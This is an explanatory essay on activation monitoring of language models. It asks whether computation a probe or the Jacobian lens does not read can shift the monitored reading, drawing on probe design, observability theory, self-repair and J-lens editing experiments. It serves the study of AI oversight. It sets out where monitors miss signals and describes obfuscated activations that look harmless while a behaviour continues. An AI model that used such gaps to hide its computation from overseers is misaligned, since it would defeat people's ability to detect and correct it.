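# Can a model steer its monitored representations from unmonitored ones?

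## What activation monitors read and what they leave unread

To produce each piece of text, a language model computes a very large quantity of intermediate numbers, called activations. Activation monitors turn some of these numbers into a score or description that people use to oversee the model. They are attractive because activations may hold evidence of something the text leaves out. But every monitor in use reads only part of what the model computes, and the question is whether the unread part can change what appears in the part that is read.

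Developers already rely on activation monitors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes small classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This work informed the classifiers that Google DeepMind now runs in user-facing Gemini. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that check the activations of two models, Sol and Terra, during generation in higher-risk uses. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system stops streaming to the user while a separate check decides whether to block the answer.

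The usual alternative is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while working through a problem, but that record is becoming less complete. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. One of the institute's tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down any steps. According to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for the earlier models tested. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought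 monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they scale. Activations are the obvious place to look for the reasoning that models don't write down.

### Tokens, layers and directions

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It gives each token a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often dozens. The vector at one layer and one token position is an activation.

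Each layer adds to the vector that reaches it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write out the standard update, which in words is:

*activation after the layer = activation before it + attention output + MLP output*

The activation at layer 20 is the starting vector plus everything that layers 1 to 20 have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. What a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative.

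The attention term moves information between positions. For each token, attention computes weights over that token and the ones before it, then adds a weighted mix of what those positions hold. If the model works something out at the word "bank", attention carries the result to a token twenty words later. The other term comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network inside each layer that transforms one position at a time. Within one pass, information travels only up the layers and forward along the text.

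A single one of an activation's several thousand numbers seldom represents a concept such as deception. Individual numbers tend to respond to several unrelated things, and nothing in the residual stream's arithmetic distinguishes one coordinate from another. A common working assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, is that a concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a fixed set of proportions among all the numbers. Under this assumption, an activation's projection on that direction measures how strongly it expresses the concept. The projection is calculated by multiplying each number in the activation by the matching number in the direction and adding the results.

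Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation and list counterexamples, including concepts that models spread over several interacting subspaces. They also describe the superposition hypothesis, which holds that models store far more concepts than an activation has numbers. The directions for these concepts then cannot all be at right angles to one another, so a strong signal for one concept leaves a faint trace in the projection for another. A reading on the "deception" direction therefore always partly reflects other concepts.

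### A linear probe on three numbers

A linear probe is a classifier that scores an activation by its projection on one learned direction. To learn the direction, researchers collect activations from examples with and without the behaviour. The simplest method is to average each group and subtract one average from the other. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a comparison of deception detectors, includes this method. The other common choice is logistic regression, which adjusts the direction to separate the labelled examples as well as possible.

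If each activation had only three numbers and the learned direction were (0.6, 0, 0.8), the score would be 0.6 times the first number plus 0.8 times the third.

| Activation | Score | Flagged at a threshold of 1.5? |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 5, 1) | 1.2 + 0 + 0.8 = 2.0 | yes |
| (2, −40, 1) | 1.2 + 0 + 0.8 = 2.0 | yes |
| (6, 5, −2) | 3.6 + 0 − 1.6 = 2.0 | yes |
| (0, 5, 1) | 0 + 0 + 0.8 = 0.8 | no |

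The top three activations are very different vectors, but they get the same score. In the second row, the number that changed has no weight in the probe. In the third row, both weighted numbers changed, but their effects cancel. The probe reads one direction in this three-dimensional space, and changes in the two dimensions perpendicular to it don't affect the score. With 5,000 numbers, there would be 4,999 such dimensions.

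Operators set the threshold using harmless data. If they score 1,000 harmless activations and choose a threshold that ten of them exceed, the false-positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, is 1%. Suppose that threshold is 1.5. If 150 of 200 activations that do involve the behaviour exceed it, the detection rate is 75% at 1% FPR. A service with a million harmless conversations a day would still get 10,000 false alarms daily, so its operators might allow the monitor to flag only one harmless case in a thousand. That could raise the threshold to 2.1, and the monitor would no longer flag the activation (2, 5, 1).

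This trade-off is steep in practice. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, replayed transcripts of Gemini agents through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied a probe for falsification to its activations at layer 27. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, meaning a randomly chosen deceptive case outscored a randomly chosen harmless one almost 98% of the time. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive transcripts at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a threshold that flagged 1%. So a direction can carry a clear signal while most deceptive cases score just below the threshold, and a modest shift in scores is then enough to turn a detection into a miss. Any claim that a monitor works or fails therefore needs to include the FPR.

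### Four kinds of partial coverage

The monitored part of a model's activations is whatever affects a given monitor's output, and the rest is unmonitored. A monitor can be limited to certain directions, layers, token positions or concepts it can identify, and most monitors are limited in several of these ways.

The three-number probe shows partial coverage of directions. Refusal, a model's tendency to decline requests, is a real example. Researchers have found a single direction in the residual stream that steers a model towards or away from refusing. Barez and colleagues caution that the model may also represent refusal in other structures that affect whether it refuses but that no one has identified. A monitor on the known direction would not read those structures.

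What a monitor captures depends partly on which layers it reads. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, uses probes that read six layers, at 30, 42, 55, 67, 80 and 90% of the model's depth. In a model with 60 layers, those would be layers 18, 25, 33, 40, 48 and 54. These readings also reflect the layers between them, because the residual stream is a running sum, so the activation at layer 25 includes whatever layers 19 to 24 added and left in place. The probes miss anything that one layer adds and another removes between two measurements, and everything that happens after layer 54. The Gemini probes of Kramár and colleagues read one layer, near the middle.

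Monitors differ in which token positions they read. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), an extreme example, models judged whether a response was deceptive, and the researchers fitted a probe to the activation at a single position, the last token before the model wrote its verdict. Kramár and colleagues' basic linear probe averages the projection over every token of the prompt, but it reads nothing that the model goes on to write. Averaging can also hide a strong signal at a single position. If one token in a hundred scores 12 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.12. Kramár and colleagues tried other ways of combining positions partly for this reason.

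Activation monitors can also miss concepts that people have no name for. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information, and they point out that a model may have concepts that people have no description for. Some monitors return words instead of a score. The Jacobian lens (J-lens), for instance, lists the words that an activation disposes a model to say. For a concept with no name, such a monitor can at best return a related word. Linear probes have the same problem during training, because people have to label the examples and can't label examples of a concept they haven't thought of.

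The narrowest monitor reads a single number, the activation's component along one direction at one layer and one token position. Over a 1,000-token text, a 60-layer model with 5,000 numbers per activation computes 300 million numbers in its residual stream. This comparison exaggerates how much the monitor misses, because the residual stream is a running sum that changes little between neighbouring layers, but we shouldn't expect one number to represent the rest.

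Unmonitored dimensions can still affect a probe's output. A probe at layer 30 depends only on the projection at layer 30, but earlier layers computed that projection from whole activations, including the dimensions the probe ignores.

### Four versions of the question

The question "Can a model steer its monitored representations from unmonitored ones?" can be read in at least four ways, and an experiment that settles it on one reading may provide very little evidence on another.

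The weakest version of the question is whether unread computation affects the reading. One would test this by changing something the monitor does not read, holding the monitored part fixed at that point, and looking for a difference in a later reading. A difference would show that a causal route exists, but not that the model is steering the reading. Readings can also change for reasons other than steering. For example, Kramár and colleagues found that one common probe design flags too many harmless prompts when the prompts are long.

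A stronger test is whether a model can change the reading on request. In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) had 25 models copy out a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated concept such as bread. All of the models could raise the reading for the concept when asked, but none could follow an instruction to think about it only at one named layer. The best result was 0.054 on a measure where the researchers set full control at 5. The models lacked this form of control even though a causal route exists, since each layer feeds the layers above it.

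An instruction tells the model which concept to raise or lower but leaves its weights (the stored numbers that determine its computation) unchanged. Training changes the weights towards whatever earned reward, even if nobody mentions a monitor. A model that follows the bread instruction well might never learn to shift a reading in training, if the reward does not depend on the reading or there is an easier way to earn it. Failure under instruction also doesn't rule out success after training. Kowalski and colleagues call their estimates floors because they neither fine-tuned the models nor searched for better prompts. Training can also shift readings without teaching the model to evade a monitor. OpenAI trains its activation classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ from one model to the next.

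An operator most needs to know whether the monitor's reading can look harmless while the behaviour continues. Activations that allow this are called obfuscated activations. A drop in the monitor's score is not enough to show them, because the score can also fall when a developer trains a model against a deception probe and the model stops deceiving, as intended. Showing obfuscation requires measuring the behaviour as well and finding that it persists while the score falls.

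The copying experiment cannot show whether a model is hiding a thought from the monitor. A model told not to think about bread while it copies a sentence about a crowded bus may be hiding the thought, or it may not be having it, since the task doesn't require it. If it isn't having the thought, the monitor's negative result is correct. Kowalski and colleagues acknowledge that their concepts are simple and safe, and that a monitor reading the transcript would immediately catch the open instruction. A convincing demonstration needs a task that the model cannot do without the computation the monitor is meant to detect.

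## How unmonitored computation changes a monitored reading

Almost all current language models are transformers, the stacks of attention and MLP layers described above. That design mostly settles the weakest version of the question, because it lets unread computation affect the reading. A pair of equations shows how.

Write *m* for the monitored part of an activation and *u* for the unmonitored part. With a linear probe, *m* is a single number, the projection on the probe's direction, and *u* is what remains of the activation without that component. One layer then changes both:

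*m′ = m + f(m, u)*

*u′ = u + g(m, u)*

The primes mark the values after the layer. The function *f* gives what the layer adds along the probe's direction, and *g* gives what it adds in every other direction. This is the same residual stream update as before, split into the part the monitor reads and the part it doesn't. The reading evolves independently of *u* only if *f* returns the same number whatever *u* is.

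The split is this clean only for monitors that read fixed directions. The J-lens has more vectors than an activation has dimensions. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the lens, these vectors may together span the whole residual stream. If they do, no fixed set of leftover directions could serve as *u*.

### Why layers don't ignore the unread part

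Each neuron in an MLP takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in the activation, applies a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to the result. For *f* to ignore *u*, every neuron that writes along the probe's direction would need zero weight on every unread direction, or the neurons' responses to *u* would have to cancel exactly. Ordinary training doesn't push towards either, because developers train the model to predict text and usually fit the probe afterwards. In the four models that *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studies, each neuron also multiplies two weighted sums, so *u* can scale the effect of *m* as well as add to it.

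Unmonitored computation can also change a monitored reading through normalisation. The model usually rescales an activation before an attention or MLP layer processes it. A common method divides each number by the root mean square of all of them. In the activation (3, 4), the root mean square is about 3.54, so the 3 becomes 0.85. In (3, 0), it is about 2.12, so the 3 becomes 1.41. Changing the second number therefore changes the input even to a neuron that puts weight only on the first.

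Attention lets *u* affect the monitored reading in two ways. First, the model computes attention weights by comparing activations at different positions, including along unread directions. Second, attention brings in information from other positions, all of which belong to *u* if the monitor reads only one position. For example, a probe on the last token of a 1,000-token prompt leaves 999 positions unread, and attention can draw on all of them.

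Some unmonitored computation has no effect on a reading. Within one forward pass, layer 31 can't affect a probe at layer 30, because information travels only up the layers. But once the model produces its next token, that token becomes part of the input, and through it layer 31 can affect what the probe reads at layer 30 from then on. A monitor that reads only the prompt avoids this but misses the whole answer.

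### A worked example

In a simple example, an activation has two numbers, *m* and *u*, and a layer has a single neuron. The neuron computes *m + u − 3* and replaces any negative result with zero. The layer then subtracts half of the neuron's output from *m* and leaves *u* unchanged.

| Activation before the layer (*m*, *u*) | Neuron's output | Reading after the layer | Flagged at a threshold of 1.5? |
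|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0 | 2.0 | yes |
| (2, 1) | 0 | 2.0 | yes |
| (2, 3) | 2 | 1.0 | no |

Before the layer, all three activations read 2, and the monitor would flag them all. One layer later, it misses the activation with *u* = 3. Since *m* started the same in every row, the difference comes entirely from *u*.

To affect behaviour, *u* must also reach the output. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final activation by a fixed matrix to get a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. So *u* can change the logits only if a later layer responds to it, or if it remains in the final activation in directions that affect the logits. The change must also be large enough to alter which tokens the model produces.

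Steering the reading hides a behaviour only if the behaviour can continue without *m*. Suppose that a later layer triggers a harmful answer whenever *u* exceeds 2. The activation (2, 3) then leads to the harmful answer, but the reading is 1.0, so the monitor misses it. If the later layer instead triggers the answer only when *m* exceeds 1.5, lowering *m* to 1.0 prevents the answer, and the monitor's negative result is correct.

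### Four cases

That leaves four possibilities for any piece of unread computation.

| Affects the reading? | Affects the behaviour? | Consequence for the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | The score moves for reasons unrelated to the behaviour |
| no | yes | The score never reflects this cause of the behaviour |
| yes | yes | The score may rise with the behaviour, or fall while the behaviour continues |
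| no | no | The monitor loses nothing by leaving this part unread |

Kramár and colleagues found that one probe design flagged too many long, harmless prompts, which shows that a probe's reading can change without a change in the model's behaviour. An unidentified refusal structure might also affect what the model does without changing the reading of a probe on the known refusal direction.

A monitor can therefore give a low score during harmful behaviour for two reasons. The cause of the behaviour may not affect the reading at all, in which case no steering has happened and the monitor is reading the wrong place. Or the unread part, *u*, may be lowering a score that would otherwise be high, in which case a sequence of readings might reveal its effect.

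The classification also depends on the input. In the worked example, *u* = 1 has no effect on the reading and *u* = 3 has a large one. If an unread direction appears to have no effect on a test set, that is weak evidence that it has no effect on other inputs.

### What a sequence of readings reveals

Control theory, the mathematics of regulating systems through limited sensors, has studied this problem since around 1960. In control theory, a system is observable if its readings are enough to work out its internal state. Kalman (1963) showed in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* that the relation between a linear system's inputs and outputs determines only the part of the system that is both completely observable and completely controllable. *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, by Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, defines a state as unobservable if starting there produces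 the same readings as starting from zero, whatever inputs the system receives.

The simplest case has no inputs. The state *x* is a list of *n* numbers. At each step a matrix *A* turns it into the next state, *x′ = Ax*, and the sensor's reading is *z = Cx*. Starting from *x*, the successive readings are *Cx*, *CAx*, *CA²x* and so on, and *x* is unobservable if all of them are zero. Checking the first *n* readings is enough, because *Aⁿ* and all higher powers of *A* are combinations of lower powers (Boyd, 2012, *Observability and state estimation*).

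Let *x* = (*m*, *u*), *C* = [1, 0], so that the sensor reads only *m*, and *A* = [[1, 1], [0, 1]]. Then *m′ = m + u* and *u′ = u*, which describes a particle moving along a line with position *m* and constant velocity *u*. A single reading of 2 doesn't determine the velocity, but if the next reading is 5, the velocity must be 3. The system is observable because *CA* = [1, 1], and (0, 0) is the only state that both *C* and *CA* send to zero.

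With the diagonal matrix *A* = [[1, 0], [0, 0.5]], *m* stays constant and *u* halves at each step. *C*, *CA* and *CA²* all equal [1, 0], and each sends (0, *u*) to zero for any *u*. So if the first reading is 2, every later reading is 2, whether *u* starts at 3 or 3,000.

A small change in how often a sensor takes readings can affect whether an unmeasured quantity can be recovered from them. Dahleh and colleagues give the example of an oscillating particle whose position is sampled at regular intervals. Two samples are normally enough to calculate its velocity. But if the interval is a whole number of half-periods, no number of samples is enough, because the particle is always at its starting position or the mirror image of it, however fast it was moving.

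More generally, in a known linear system without noise, an observer with enough readings can recover whatever combination of unread coordinates steers the readings. This is because if two states give the same first *n* readings, their difference gives *n* zero readings, and therefore zero readings forever. So any difference between states that ever changes a reading must change at least one of the first *n*.

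The observer can recover only that combination, though. Suppose that *m′ = m + u₁ + u₂* and that both unread numbers stay constant. Readings of 2 and 5 show that *u₁ + u₂* = 3, but the pair could be (3, 0) or (1, 2). If the behaviour depends on *u₁ − u₂*, the readings carry no information about that difference, and as Boyd notes, no signal processing can resolve this kind of ambiguity. A linear system can't steer its readings with a quantity that can't be recovered from them, but its behaviour may still depend on such a quantity.

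An operator needs to recover only the quantity on which the behaviour depends, not all of *u*. Control theorists call this weaker requirement functional observability.

### Why the result weakens in a transformer

Boyd's text and the one by Dahleh and colleagues both use moving particles as examples. Treating a transformer's layers as the time steps and a probe's score as the sensor reading is an extrapolation that neither text makes, and the conditions for the linear result mostly don't hold in a transformer.

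Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) apply observability to language models in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, but they take the output tokens as the readings. They prove that a model working only on visible text is observable in this sense. Such a model carries only the text from one token to the next, so a record of the full text leaves nothing out. A system prompt that the user can't see breaks the result, because different hidden states can then lead to the same output. An operator who has the full text and the weights can always recompute every activation, so for an activation monitor, observability concerns how much its own few readings determine. Even if the operator recovered *u* in full, they would have its numerical values but not know what those values mean.

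Some other architectures are closer to the linear case. The survey *When control meets large language models* (2026) describes work on Mamba, a family of language models that carry a running state from token to token. Researchers have put these models' matrices into a form that guarantees observability, which means the full state can be inferred from the outputs.

Transformer layers are nonlinear, so no single matrix *A* describes a layer. Glad (2014), in the lecture series *Dynamic Systems*, shows that the successive readings of a nonlinear system form a set of nonlinear equations in the state. Solving them would recover the state, but they may have no unique solution. In the worked example, (2, 0) and (2, 1) give the same reading however many times the layer repeats, even though a larger *u* would change the reading. A layer might also respond to the size of *u* but not its sign. The readings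 would then show that *u* is either 3 or −3, which isn't enough to predict a harmful behaviour that occurs only at −3.

Hermann and Krener extended Kalman's approach to nonlinear systems in *Nonlinear Controllability and Observability* (1977). Liu and colleagues point out that the nonlinear version of the matrix test relies on smoothness assumptions that don't apply to language models, at least when the state is a string of discrete tokens.

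Noise distorts the estimate of *u* most when the coupling is weak. If *m′ = m + 0.01u*, the observer must multiply the difference between two readings by 100 to get *u*, so an error of 0.1 in one reading becomes an error of 10 in the estimate. A transformer's computation is almost exactly repeatable, so the noise here would be everything else that layers write along the probe's direction, including faint traces of other concepts from superposition. Attention also adds material from unread positions. Boyd's observer can subtract the effect of known inputs, but a monitor has no measurements of these contributions and can't subtract them.

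A monitor that reads only one layer, like the Gemini probes, does not get a sequence of readings. In the constant-velocity system, a single reading of 5 after one step could mean that the object started at position 5 with velocity 0 or at position 2 with velocity 3. The linear result may need as many readings as the state has numbers. Even a probe at every layer of a 60-layer model would supply only 60 readings per token position, enough to determine at most 60 combinations of the 5,000 numbers in an activation.

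### Self-repair

In trained models, what later layers add along a direction depends on the output of earlier layers. The evidence comes from ablation experiments. When researchers delete or replace one component's output, later components often make up for part of the loss, an effect known as self-repair.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave an early account of how later layers compensate for a disrupted earlier one in *The Hydra Effect*. They took a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family and 1,209 factual prompts, and tracked the logit of the token that the model favoured. They then replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts. In their examples, replacing the output of attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute much more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the favoured token's logit, also lowered it less. For middle layers,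 these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model had been trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training, which earlier researchers had suspected as the cause.

Of these two responses, only backup requires unread information. McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difference with a toy model, *y = x + f(x, s)*, where *s* is the input, *x* is a component that normally carries it and *y* is the output. If *f = −x*, a later layer is erasing whatever *x* wrote. This erasure requires no information except *x* itself, and it stops when *x* is removed. A true backup adds nothing while *x* carries *s* and supplies *s* once *x* is gone, so it must get *s* from somewhere else. If *x* is the monitored part, a reading that depends on *m* alone is compatible with erasure but not with a backup.

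There is good evidence that GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, has backup attention heads (units within an attention layer) that compensate when other heads are ablated, or disabled. In a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three heads help write "Mary" to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that the correct name's logit is normally 2.57 higher than the wrong one's, and that ablating all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the three heads together with the backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. The margin is in effect a reading along one direction of the final activation, and the backups restore it with information that doesn't come from the three ablated heads.

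Self-repair is less consistent on ordinary text. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual attention heads in several model families. Many later layers compensated, but the repair was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token, sometimes more than making up for the loss. They attribute perhaps 30% of it to the final normalisation step. Removing a head whose output pointed in a similar direction to the rest of the activation makes the activation smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and what remains grows. This is the clearest case of unmonitored numbers changing a monitored one, since the divisor depends on all of them. It is a side effect of arithmetic, although Rushing and Nanda had first assumed that models were repairing themselves intentionally. They also warn that an ablation can create internal states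 that no real input would produce.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that most of what looks like a response to damage is already happening in the undamaged model. They had four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, judge whether statements were true or false. In each one, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers didn't delete this signal. They varied its strength from its normal value, through neutral, to that of the opposite verdict, and measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed. (These are single neurons or similar units, each of which writes along a fixed direction.) For 68 of them, the contribution followed a sloping straight line:

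*contribution = baseline + slope × strength of the upstream signal*

Of these, 52 had a negative slope, meaning they oppose the signal more as it grows stronger. Ablating the upstream neuron reduces this opposition, which looks like repair. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at two intermediate strengths, with a typical error of 9% of each direction's range. The response levelled off once the researchers moved the signal past its value for the opposite verdict.

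This brings real models somewhat closer to the linear case than the previous section's objections suggest, at least for signals of ordinary size. The size of a slope can also be partly predicted from the weights. It correlated at between 0.55 and 0.82, depending on the model, with how well the upstream neuron's output lined up with a later direction's input weights. So developers might be able to estimate, without running the model, which unread components affect a reading. However, the evidence covers one task at one token position, and the weights predicted only the size of the effect, not whether it would raise or lower the verdict.

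These results are in tension with the idea of dormant backups. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in the intact model, because the two have the same activation and ablating either one alone changes nothing. Only removing the primary component distinguishes them. If real backups were like this, no test on the intact model could show that an unread component affects neither the reading nor the behaviour. Real backups seem to be less well hidden. Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test on the same task were already opposing the signal before any ablation. Gong and colleagues' best score from the intact model identified the eight backup heads with an AUROC of 0.665, which is poor but better than chance (0.5). Conditional testing, which removes other components and tests again, did far better, at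 0.941, so anyone claiming that part of a model is irrelevant to a monitor should use it.

Self-repair shows that later layers compensate for changes along a direction, sometimes with information from elsewhere. But an ablation usually changes *m* and *u* together, so it can't measure how much of the response is due to *u*. Measuring that requires clamping *m* at its undisturbed value while *u* changes, as in the J-lens experiments in the next section.

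### Which unread directions a layer uses

A layer may respond to only a few directions in practice, even if it can respond to any. *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Subspace Channel Hypothesis, which says that each layer's response to a feature (a direction that represents something in the model) depends mainly on the part of the feature in a small subspace specific to that layer, called a channel. If this is right, *f* at any given layer depends mainly on the part of *u* inside that layer's channel, and most of *u* has little effect on the reading there.

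One test of the idea used GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers and 768 numbers per activation. For 1,000 features at each layer, the test computed how every later layer would respond to a small push in that feature's direction. A linear map from features to responses was then fitted for each of the 66 pairs of layers and restricted to 64 dimensions. Maps that ended at the same layer had much more similar subspaces than maps that ended at different layers, and the similarity fell as the distance between the end layers grew.

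This supports the hypothesis only indirectly. The comparison uses the space of each map's outputs, where a layer writes its response, but the hypothesis is about the directions a layer reads, which correspond to the map's input side. A layer could write to its own small subspace and still read from a wide range of directions. Lee and colleagues also chose 64 in advance, by dividing 768 by the number of layers, so it isn't an estimate of a real channel's width.

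Even narrow channels would not isolate a reading across many layers. If neighbouring layers read different directions, information that layer 5 ignores may be read by layer 8 and then affect the monitored direction. Some directions also seem to have far more connections than others. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that J-lens vectors interact more broadly than other vectors with the weights of both earlier and later layers. A monitor built on the J-lens would therefore read directions that an unusually large share of the model's unmonitored computation can change.

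## What the Jacobian lens reads and what drives its readings

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the J-lens, a method that reads an activation as a list of words. They studied it mostly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They came close to the test that ablations can't provide by changing content outside the part that the lens reads, holding the readout at its undisturbed value, and checking whether the change still affected the answer.

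### From an activation to a list of words

Slightly raising one number in an activation at layer 20 shifts every number in the model's final activations a little, at the same token position and at later ones. A Jacobian is the table of these rates of change. Its entry in row *i* and column *j* is the change in the *i*th final number per unit change in the *j*th number at layer 20.

These rates depend on the text, because the same push can have different effects in a recipe and in a contract. Gurnee and colleagues wanted the effect that an activation has in general, so they averaged the Jacobian over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, and over every pair of a starting position *t* and an equal or later position *t′*. This gives one matrix for each layer *ℓ*:

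*J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)*

To read an activation *h*, they multiply it by *J_ℓ*, as if that single matrix replaced all the remaining layers. They then apply the model's own last steps:

*lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))*

Here *norm* is the model's final rescaling, and *W_U* is its fixed matrix for computing logits. The softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1. Sorting the tokens by these numbers gives the list of words.

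The rows of *W_U J_ℓ* are the J-lens vectors, one for each token in the vocabulary. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) describes each vector as the direction in which a small change to the activation raises that token's score most steeply, on average and to a first approximation. Apart from the rescaling, a token's score is the activation's projection onto its vector. The lens is therefore a large set of linear probes whose directions come from the model's gradients, so it needs no labeled examples.

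In a toy version, activations have two numbers and the vocabulary is "cat", "dog" and "pet". The Jacobian is [[1, 0], [0, 1]] in one context and [[1, 2], [0, 1]] in another, so the average is [[1, 1], [0, 1]]. If the rows of *W_U* for "cat", "dog" and "pet" are (1, −1), (0, 1) and (1, 0), multiplying each by the average Jacobian gives the J-lens vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Ignoring the rescaling, the activation (3, 1) scores 3 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 4 for "pet", so the lens ranks "pet" first, then "cat", then "dog".

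In Sonnet 4.5, the lens can show steps that the model never writes down. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers "8", and "spider" appears in the readout at the middle layers. To test whether the model uses this content, Gurnee and colleagues swapped it. A swap exchanges the amounts of two J-lens vectors in the activation and leaves everything at right angles to both vectors unchanged. In the toy version, swapping "cat" and "dog" turns (3, 1) into (1, 3). When they swapped "spider" with "ant", the model's answer changed from "8" to "6".

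The readout is approximate because one matrix stands in for many nonlinear layers. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) explains why the averaged Jacobian comes close to the best possible linear readout, and traces the remaining error to nonlinear layers and to activations that don't follow a bell curve. An older method, the tuned lens, learns to predict the model's output from each layer, and tends to show the answer without the intermediate steps, which an overseer would usually want to see. On one two-step prompt, the J-lens showed the intermediate step, "Mars", before the answer, "red", while the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the model's depth onwards.

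### What J-space covers

Gurnee and colleagues define J-space, at each layer, as the set of activations that are sums of at most *k* J-lens vectors, each multiplied by a non-negative number. They usually set *k* at 25 or less. J-space is not a subspace, such as a plane inside three-dimensional space, because a subspace must contain the sum of any two of its members and every multiple of each member, including negative ones, and J-space does neither.

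With *k* = 1, the J-space of the toy model is three rays from the origin, through (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The points (2, 0) and (0, 1) lie on these rays, but their sum, (2, 1), does not, and neither does (−1, 0). Yet the three vectors span the whole plane, just as a real model's J-lens vectors typically span the entire residual stream. J-space exists at every layer, although its contents make sense only in some of them, so Barez and colleagues are wrong to describe it as a range of layers.

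To split an activation, Gurnee and colleagues take the nearest point in J-space as the J-space component and call the difference the remainder. For (3, 1) with *k* = 1, the nearest point is (3, 0), on the "cat" ray, and the remainder is (0, 1). That remainder lies on the "dog" ray, which is why "dog" scores 1 in the ranked list. So the remainder can still affect the lens's full ranking. But at the layer where the activation is split, it doesn't affect the scores of the words chosen for the J-space component, and this is all that "unread" means in the experiments below.

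The J-space component accounts for a small part of each activation. It never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what a random set of directions of the same size explained. A median of about 25 J-lens vectors were active at once. With the model's layers numbered from 0 to 100, the readouts were coherent between about 38 and 92. Earlier readouts were mostly noise, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers lack this kind of content or the lens fails to pick it up. After layer 92, the lens mostly shows the word the model is about to write.

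The lens also can name only single tokens, so "blackmail" shows up as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". The researchers built an extension that handles longer words from a prepared list, but it sometimes skips the intermediate steps and shows the answer, as the tuned lens does.

In the middle layers, MLPs amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, so J-space can have a large influence despite its small share of variance. But it seems to hold few unrelated ideas at a time. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, the readouts at any comma contained only about six of them across layers, and one or two at any single layer.

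### Editing the remainder

In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and then name it. They computed a vector for each concept by recording the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracting the average over 100 other concepts. They split each vector into a J-space component, which approximated it with 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space component held only 6–7% of the variance. They then swapped the model's chosen item for another, using either the J-space components or the remainders, and counted a success if the new item was among the model's five most likely answers.

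Another experiment used 90 two-hop questions, which require an unstated intermediate step, like identifying the spider in the question about legs. Here the researchers built each concept's vector from prompts that implied the concept in different ways, then split that vector using 25 J-lens vectors. A swap succeeded if the model's top answer changed to the one the new concept implied.

In both experiments, they repeated the remainder swaps while clamping the relevant J-lens coordinates at their undisturbed values.

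| Task | J-space components swapped | Remainders swapped | Remainders swapped, lens coordinates clamped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the chosen item | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Answer a two-hop question | 61% | 28% | 6% |

The last two columns show how the unread part affected the answers. Let *m* be the strength of a concept's J-lens vectors and *u* the remainder. Editing *u* at one layer leaves *m* unchanged there. The next layer computes *m′ = m + f(m, u)*, and if *f* responds to the edited *u* by writing the new concept's J-lens vectors, *m* changes from that layer on. Clamping undoes that change at each layer but leaves the edit to *u* in place, so the swap would still work if *u* affected the answer without changing *m*. With clamping, the success rate in the two-hop task fell from 28% to 6%, so most of the successful swaps seem to have worked because later layers rewrote unread content into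 the readable part.

This is evidence that unread computation can change a reading, which is the weakest version of the question. It is also mildly reassuring about the lens as a monitor, because the unread computation moved the reading towards the new concept before that concept affected the answer. The remaining 6%, or about five prompts, might reflect a route that the lens doesn't read, or related words that the clamp didn't cover.

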